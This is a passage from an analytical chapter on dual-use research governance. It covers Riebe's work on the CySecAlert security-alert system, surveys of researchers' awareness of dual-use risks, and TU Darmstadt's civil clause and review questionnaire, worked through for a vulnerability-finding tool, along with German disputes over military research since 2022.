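In her dissertation, Riebe used value sensitive design to study open-source intelligence, the automated analysis of publicly available data, as a tool for cybersecurity. The work centred on CySecAlert, a system that used Twitter posts to generate alerts about security events. Computer emergency response teams, which deal with cyberattacks, need such warnings early. The technology is dual-use because a system like this could also search public posts for information about people.

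The research combined conceptual, empirical and technical studies. One examined how German emergency teams at federal and state level are organised, which technology they use and how they work together. Another analysed the values these tools affect and the conflicts between those values. Riebe and her colleagues also surveyed a representative sample of the German population about privacy and acceptance, and built and evaluated the alert system.

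In the survey, greater acceptance of such systems was associated with transparency about how the authorities use them and with less mistrust. This doesn't prove that publishing the rules would win over people who already distrust the authorities. The technical work gave designers a more useful result, which was that the system could collect less data and perform better by relying on networks of experts. Riebe considers this preferable for legal and social reasons too.

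Privacy and performance therefore favoured the same design, which will not always happen. The flaw-finding program, for example, would be less reliable without exploits. Collecting less data protects people whom the designers never meant to watch, but it does little to stop a later owner from changing the list of people a system like CySecAlert watches from security experts to journalists.

### Do researchers notice the problem?

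All three versions of the chapter cite a figure of 11% for editors in engineering and technology. It comes from a survey that Oltmann (2015) reported in *Dual Use Research*. Oltmann emailed 7,500 senior editors of scientific journals, and about 760 (10.1%) replied. Among life-science editors, 4.8% said they had had to consider whether to publish dual-use research, compared with 7.2% in other disciplines. That 7.2% represents at most about 55 editors, only some of whom worked in engineering and technology.

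According to the 2019 chapter, the engineering editors "had to consider" dual-use questions. In the 2024 version they "had to address" them, and in the 2026 version Riebe and colleagues write that the editors "came across" them in submitted papers. Oltmann asked about a decision on whether to publish. The 2026 version correctly mentions submissions, but editors can come across a question without having to decide it. The later versions use the figure as evidence of awareness among researchers, but it is weak evidence because editors who don't recognise a dual-use problem would not report one.

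Some journal editors were evidently unfamiliar with the term "dual use". *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey by Resnik and colleagues in which 155 of 400 life-science journals replied and only 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use papers. One editor had handled such papers without knowing the term, and another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant two methods of peer review. In Switzerland, according to *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, scientists working with dangerous pathogens were well aware of the risks, as were some synthetic biologists. Participants rated awareness elsewhere in biology as low, even among biosafety officers. Computer scientists who look to biology as a model should not assume that all biologists are alert to dual-use risks.

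For *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) surveyed people working on language technology between April and June 2022. Of the 48 who completed the questionnaire, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. The largest group, 31.8%, took no steps to prevent misuse. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support.

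Another 208 people started the questionnaire but did not finish it, and those who finished were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. Most worked in Europe or North America. The survey predates ChatGPT, so the levels of concern may well have changed. The gap between concern and action is more informative than those levels, because it appeared even in a group that probably cared more than most.

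Respondents mainly discussed misuse while planning a project and writing it up, and less after submitting the paper. But harms are often easier to identify once a program exists. Kaffee and colleagues therefore wrote a checklist for use at the start of a project and before publication. Its eight questions cover the intended use, four kinds of harmful or military application, the use of resources for limiting misuse, ethics training and ethics board approval.

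The checklist is short enough for people to use, but its question about military applications has the same weakness as the civil-military test, since even a word processor would get a yes. The checklist also lacks guidance on what to do after a yes. Kaffee and colleagues call checklists a starting point, and this one would be more useful if a team added the likelihood and severity ratings that Righetti and Boulanin describe.

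### What to publish

For sensitive results, Riebe and Reuter recommend risk communication, in which scientists, officials and the public exchange information and opinions about a risk. This can improve a decision about publication, but it doesn't determine what a researcher should release.

A 1985 directive provided for either open publication or classification of fundamental research, and these were long the only two choices in American policy. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* reports that editors who received papers on making viruses more dangerous almost always published them in full, usually after asking for more safety details. The editors Oltmann surveyed were less permissive. Of those who had faced the question, 38.9% in the life sciences and 48.4% in other fields declined to publish the work. The findings are compatible because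 Oltmann did not limit the survey to virus experiments.

Righetti and Boulanin acknowledge that open work can end up in weapons, and give the example of Betaflight, free flight-control software that Ukrainian manufacturers use in attack drones. But they think closing research indiscriminately would do great damage. They suggest measures between complete openness and secrecy, such as removing dangerous details, releasing a project in stages, giving access only to vetted users, or publishing a version with fewer functions. Licences that prohibit harmful uses are another option, though they are unlikely to deter a criminal.

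Kaffee and colleagues warn that restricted access can also keep out legitimate users, and volunteers without institutional backing may find vetting hardest to pass. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, accept that censorship can be justified when the possible applications are catastrophic, but they fear that regulators will use crude cost-benefit reasoning to justify excessive restrictions.

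A sensible plan for the flaw-finding program would be to warn the maintainers first, give them time to fix the flaws, and then publish the method and the version that marks suspicious lines. Any exploit-writing function would be offered only to vetted users. The legal drawback is that the public-domain exemption from export controls would not cover the function the university withholds.

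## Applying the civil clause at TU Darmstadt

A researcher who finds a risk in a project may still have to persuade a sponsor or a head of department to act on it. A civil clause makes this easier, because the researcher can appeal to university policy as well as to conscience. TU Darmstadt's clause is worth studying because the university set up a procedure for applying it, whereas Riebe and colleagues note that many other universities only issued a declaration.

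The university first committed itself in a resolution of 14 February 1973, which was meant to keep out military funding rather than prevent military research. By 2011 newer statutes had made the resolution less prominent, and members of the university began to discuss a replacement. In the guidelines attached to the motion, TU Darmstadt gave two further reasons for acting: other universities were debating their own clauses, and stagnating state funding was making universities more dependent on outside money, some of which might come from military sources.

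On 2 October 2012, TU Darmstadt (2012) announced that its University Assembly had unanimously adopted the clause as part of the university's constitution. (The 2024 version of the chapter attributes the adoption to the Senate.) The Senate's main contribution was to settle the review procedure and its questionnaire in November 2014.

### Aims, purposes and applications

In the German text, research, teaching and study are committed "exclusively" to peaceful aims, but only "should" serve civilian purposes. The English translation on the university's website leaves out "should", which makes the clause sound stricter than it is.

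The 2012 guidelines define an aim as a desirable overall state of affairs, which can be peaceful or warlike. A purpose is the intended result of a particular activity, and it can be civilian or military. The application is how people use the result. Aims must be peaceful. Military purposes are exceptions that need a special justification, and they can serve peaceful aims if they involve supply, reconnaissance, immediate defence or securing an area. A new landmine would not meet the requirement for a peaceful aim. Better body armour for UN peacekeepers has a military purpose and application, but a team could justify it by its peaceful aim.

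This distinction avoids a 2016 dispute in Bremen over a women's computer science degree run jointly with the armed forces. Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl (2018), in *Introducing civil clauses against expanding military research at German Universities*, recount that a lawyer read "peaceful" in the Bremen clause as "non-military", which ruled out all cooperation. The state government replied that a defensive army keeps the peace. Under the Darmstadt clause, both sides could have agreed that the degree's purpose was military and argued about its aim.

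It also shows that Riebe and Reuter overstate the restriction if they mean Darmstadt's clause when they write that some universities use such clauses to prohibit military research "entirely". Elsewhere in the chapter they describe a weaker restriction. The 2024 version keeps the word "entirely" but adds that civil clauses do not prevent all military-related research.

### The eight questions

Researchers fill in the questionnaire themselves. According to TU Darmstadt's *Completing the Zivilklausel checklist*, the questionnaire is meant to uncover "pointers to potential problems", not grounds for excluding a project. A "yes" is reassuring for questions 1, 2, 3 and 5 but a warning for the other four, so a project cannot be assessed by counting the "yes" answers.

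The first two questions concern the research itself. Question 1 is whether the project is purely basic research. If so, the researcher skips to question 5, because basic research usually has no identifiable purpose. Question 2 is whether the aims are peaceful. This includes whether anyone might use the results to support violence against individuals or to terrorise whole groups. The university gives the example of a strategy for psychological warfare.

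Questions 3 to 5 are about the project's design. Question 3 is whether its purposes are exclusively civilian, and the guidance lists groundwater, passenger cars and Goethe's love poetry as clear cases. It also counts police use of force as civilian. Spyware for detectives could therefore pass question 3, although it might still fail question 2.

A team that pursues military purposes, or can't rule them out, answers Question 4: do those purposes go beyond protection, supply, intelligence and immediate defence? The university defines these exceptions narrowly. Intelligence means identifying threats, immediate defence covers only the kind of weapon that police need, and protection does not include military intervention in another state to protect its population.

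Question 5, the most practical part of the guidance, is whether the team has geared the design to peaceful uses. Engineers can build a light rescue robot so that nobody can armour it, or a mobile solar panel so that nobody can camouflage it. This is harder with software, because a later user with the source code can often restore what the developers left out.

Questions 6 and 7 deal with funding. In question 6, researchers state whether the sponsor is a military body or a defence company. A "yes" only means that they must also answer question 7, which is whether the university might become too dependent on the sponsor to refuse its wishes. Dependence can also mean losing influence over how the sponsor uses the results. However, under the guidance, the sponsor can affect whether the purpose of research is military. Work in number theory, for example, would have a military purpose if a defence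 ministry paid for it.

Question 8 is whether military secrecy could delay or restrict publication. The university distinguishes this from protecting industrial secrets, and treats a need for military secrecy as a clear sign that a project has gone beyond dual use into military use. This makes military secrecy close to a ground for exclusion, despite the assurances in the introduction to the guidance.

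### Who decides

The researcher is the first to decide how the civil clause applies to a project. In a borderline case, the researcher can add a written statement to the project's file or consult the Ethics Commission. TU Darmstadt's *Mission*, the Commission's description of its work, also mentions the option of dropping the project.

The Commission's rules are in the *Satzung der Technischen Universität Darmstadt für die Bildung einer Ethikkommission* (2015). The Commission has ten members: five professors, two other employees, two students and a lawyer qualified to serve as a judge. Only the project's leader, an internal committee for interdisciplinary research or the executive board member responsible for research can refer a project to it, so a worried doctoral student or an outside critic can't.

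If the Commission has doubts, it must hear the project leader before it votes, and the leader may revise and resubmit the proposal. In civil-clause cases, it weighs the arguments in writing and then either supports the project or advises against it. The executive board receives a copy. Under the statutes, decisions on carrying out or funding research on human subjects should wait for the Commission's vote, but there is no such rule for civil-clause cases.

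The 2012 guidelines called for a stronger procedure, with sanctions to back up Senate decisions and the reasons for each decision open to the whole university. Instead, the Commission meets in private and its members must keep its business confidential. Confidentiality suits security research, but it makes the procedure hard to judge. The Commission reports to the Senate every year and must list civil-clause cases separately, but no figures on these cases appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how many projects it has reviewed or whether it has ever advised against one.

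The procedure was still in place in December 2026. TU Darmstadt lists compliance with the clause among the Commission's tasks and has scheduled six meetings for 2027, with applications due about 11 days before each.

### The flaw-finding program

The table shows answers to the questionnaire for the university program that finds security flaws and gets 40% of its funding from a company that also sells to armed forces. The last column is a judgement, because the guidance allows a statement or a referral but requires neither.

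| Question | Answer | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Only basic research? | No. The team is building a usable tool | Nothing |
| 2. Peaceful aims? | Yes, if the aim is to repair flaws | Nothing |
| 3. Only civilian purposes? | No. The company could pass findings to military customers | An answer to question 4 |
| 4. Military purposes beyond the four exceptions? | No, if armed forces use it to repair their own systems. Probably yes, if it writes exploits for breaking into others' | A statement, or a referral if it writes exploits |
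| 5. Design geared to peaceful uses? | Yes, if it only marks suspicious lines. Doubtful, if it writes exploits | A referral if it writes exploits |
| 6. Military or defence-industry sponsor? | Yes in the chapter's wording, which covers any firm that sells to the military. In the university's, only if the company has a defence technology business | An answer to question 7 |
| 7. Risk of dependence? | Possibly. The project might not survive without the 40% | A statement |
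| 8. Delay for military secrecy? | It depends on why the company wants six months | A statement if the reason is commercial, a referral if it is military |

The version that only marks suspicious lines could probably go ahead with a statement explaining the company's role. The team should refer the version that writes exploits. The team should also ask the company to state its reason for the delay in the contract, because the answer to question 8 depends on that reason.

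Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl suggest four shorter questions for telling military from civilian work: who pays, who chooses the topic, who controls the results, and who decides on publication. The Darmstadt questionnaire covers money and publication well and control of the results in part, but it has no direct question about who chose the topic. That matters here because the team's peaceful intentions would count for less if the company had suggested looking for flaws in a particular program that its military customers want to break into.

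The civil-military test also leaves out crime, which is the bigger omission. A team could give reassuring answers to every question and still release a tool that blackmailers would find useful. A project that passes the civil clause therefore still needs a wider assessment.

### Lost funding and academic freedom

Critics say that a civil clause costs a university money and that the grants go to private institutes instead. Some supporters accept that the grants will go elsewhere. Schlögl-Flierl and Merkl quote Ernst Schmachtenberg, then rector of RWTH Aachen, who thought that if politicians want armaments research, institutes created for that purpose should do it. Supporters also argue that relying on lucrative outside contracts is a form of outside control. TU Darmstadt's guidelines suggested that the university consider compensating researchers, within limits, for projects they had to refuse.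 That would have been fair to the researchers who lost funding, but the 2015 statutes do not include it.

The size of the loss is uncertain. Two German news organisations found in 2013 that state universities were receiving more and more research money from the German defence ministry and the Pentagon. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2024), a foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats, argues that military research has lost relative importance since 1990. Both can be true, because military funding at universities can grow while civilian research budgets grow faster. If the foundation is right, civil clauses respond to a smaller threat than their supporters think and cost universities less than critics fear.

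The objection from academic freedom is more serious. Joachim Krause, a political scientist at Kiel, said a civil clause would have hindered his work with the defence ministry on the lessons of the Afghanistan deployment. The Deutscher Hochschulverband, an association of German academics, argued in 2014 that criminal law, weapons control and foreign trade law already deal with misuse. This is only partly convincing, because those laws mostly apply once someone has a weapon to build or goods to ship, and a university may want to act earlier.

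Supporters appeal to the peaceful purpose of the German constitution, whose Article 26 forbids preparations for a war of aggression. But the constitution also provides for armed forces, so it can't by itself justify refusing to work on national defence. TU Darmstadt instead argued that its clause governs only how research is organised. Under the law of the state of Hesse, university bodies may organise and coordinate research but must not impair a researcher's freedom to choose questions and methods. This argument would be weak for a binding ban, since a ban on military projects would rule out some research questions altogether. It is much stronger for the Darmstadt procedure, which is legally safe because it ends only in advice, though this also makes it weak.

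### Can anyone keep civilian and military work apart?

Spill-over is the movement of knowledge, people or technology between civilian and military research. If spill-over is common, a civil clause may achieve little, because an army can use results from a purely civilian laboratory. Opponents of civil clauses also point to the civilian benefits of military research, such as the internet and satellite navigation.

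Riebe, Schmid and Reuter looked for ways to measure spill-over in two studies, both part of a wider project on dual-use risks in software development, according to TU Darmstadt's *IT Research of Concern*. *Measuring Spillover Effects from Defense to Civilian Sectors* (2021) uses networks of experts on LinkedIn, where people list their past and present jobs, as evidence of knowledge moving between sectors. *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* (2022) combines several methods to study how AI, and with it the EU's idea of trustworthy AI, spreads between civilian and defence research. Patents were useful here because citations between them can also reveal networks of experts.

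Each method captures only part of the transfer between defence and civilian work. A change of job doesn't show that a person used what they had learned, and people in secret work may leave it off a public profile. Patent data leave out software that companies keep secret and code that developers publish freely, which would include the flaw-finding program. The LinkedIn study looks at movement from defence to civilian work, whereas a civil clause is mainly meant to prevent the reverse. The study of AI is more relevant because it covers both directions.

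Even a perfect measurement of spill-over would not settle the objection. In an industry with heavy spill-over, a given team might still be able to identify its sponsor, choose a safer design or refuse a secrecy agreement, which are the things the Darmstadt questionnaire covers. The clause does not promise that no army will ever use a university's results. Spill-over would be a strong argument against such a promise.

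### How many universities have a clause

The number of civil clauses at German universities and colleges rose from about ten at the start of the century to more than sixty by 2018, with most of the growth between 2011 and 2014. Riebe and Reuter give the number as both 62 and 63 out of 429 institutions. Their percentage, 14.69%, fits 63. The 2024 version reports 76, a figure from a network that campaigns for civil clauses. *Security, Science, Responsibility*, a report by the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) on a conference in December 2025, gives about 70, or roughly one institution in six.

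The difference between 76 and 70 is not good evidence of a decline, because the later number is rounded and may come from a different count. All these totals also include very different promises. Göttingen's researchers "strive for peace in the world", while Cologne decided in 2012 to do no military research and not to cooperate with the arms industry. A university could weaken its clause almost to nothing and still be counted.

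### The dispute since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine, politicians called on universities to help equip the armed forces, which put all these clauses under pressure. Bavaria went furthest, with a law that since August 2024 has barred universities from restricting research to civilian uses and allowed results to be used for the military purposes of Germany and its NATO allies.

A trade union and many other applicants challenged the law before the Bavarian Constitutional Court. In *Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026), the court rejected the challenge to the ban as inadmissible because the applicants had not shown how the ban might violate a fundamental right, so it remains in force. The court reasoned that the ban widens the freedom of individual researchers, who can still refuse military work, and that universities can't invoke academic freedom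 against their own researchers. A university might still argue that the ban violates its right to govern itself. The court left open whether universities can enforce such a right, since no university was an applicant.

In the same ruling, the court struck down a duty for universities to cooperate with the armed forces whenever the state's science ministry found this necessary for national security. It held that defence is a matter for the federal parliament, so Bavaria had no power to impose the duty. The court left in place a milder provision that universities "should" cooperate.

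The ruling has no direct effect on Darmstadt, which is in Hesse. Even Bavaria's law might not forbid a clause like Darmstadt's. The Bavarian government told the court that the law prohibits only a total ban on military research, and that universities may still focus on non-military research. On that reading, a clause that allows justified exceptions might be allowed, although the word "exclusively" would be open to challenge. The court's argument about individual freedom is also weaker against a procedure that only gives advice.

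In *On security-related research and development at universities*, a resolution of 28 April 2026, the German Rectors' Conference (HRK), which represents 272 universities, says that universities contribute to peace and security but decide the nature and scope of their contribution themselves. In its press release, *Sicherheitsrelevante Forschung und Entwicklung* (2026), the HRK also asks for support. If universities can decide how they contribute, they must be free to keep or abandon a civil clause, which is hard to reconcile with Bavaria's ban on such clauses.

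Paderborn used that freedom to weaken its clause. Until July 2026, its constitution committed the university "exclusively" to civilian and peaceful purposes. Before the vote, AStA Uni Paderborn's *Civil Clause (Zivilklausel)* (2026), a notice from the students' committee, reported new wording under which the university "contributes to a peaceful and democratic society". The Senate approved a change on 8 July. The student parliament's *Stellungnahme Zivilklausel* (2026) called this a de facto abolition and complained that the process had been opaque. Calling it a de facto abolition seems fair, because almost any project is compatible with the new sentence, whereas a researcher could have cited the old one when refusing a weapons contract.

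Riebe and Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at TU Dortmund, entered this dispute with a statement against undermining the separation of civilian and military research. It is a section of *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (Altmann, Amaldi et al., 2025), a longer paper that both co-authored. The paper responds to proposals from the European Commission and the German government to bring civilian and military research closer together. It raises concerns that money for civilian research will go to military projects and that restricting cooperation to political allies will encourage another arms race. It also argues that only purely civilian projects can guarantee open access to results.

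This position is compatible with the chapter's concession that spill-over makes civilian and military work hard to separate. Knowledge can cross between the sectors even if universities and defence laboratories keep separate budgets, sponsors and rules on secrecy. The argument about openness is strongest for basic science, such as the particle physics at CERN, whose founding convention rules out work for military requirements. It is weaker for security software, where even a purely civilian team may have good reason to delay publication.
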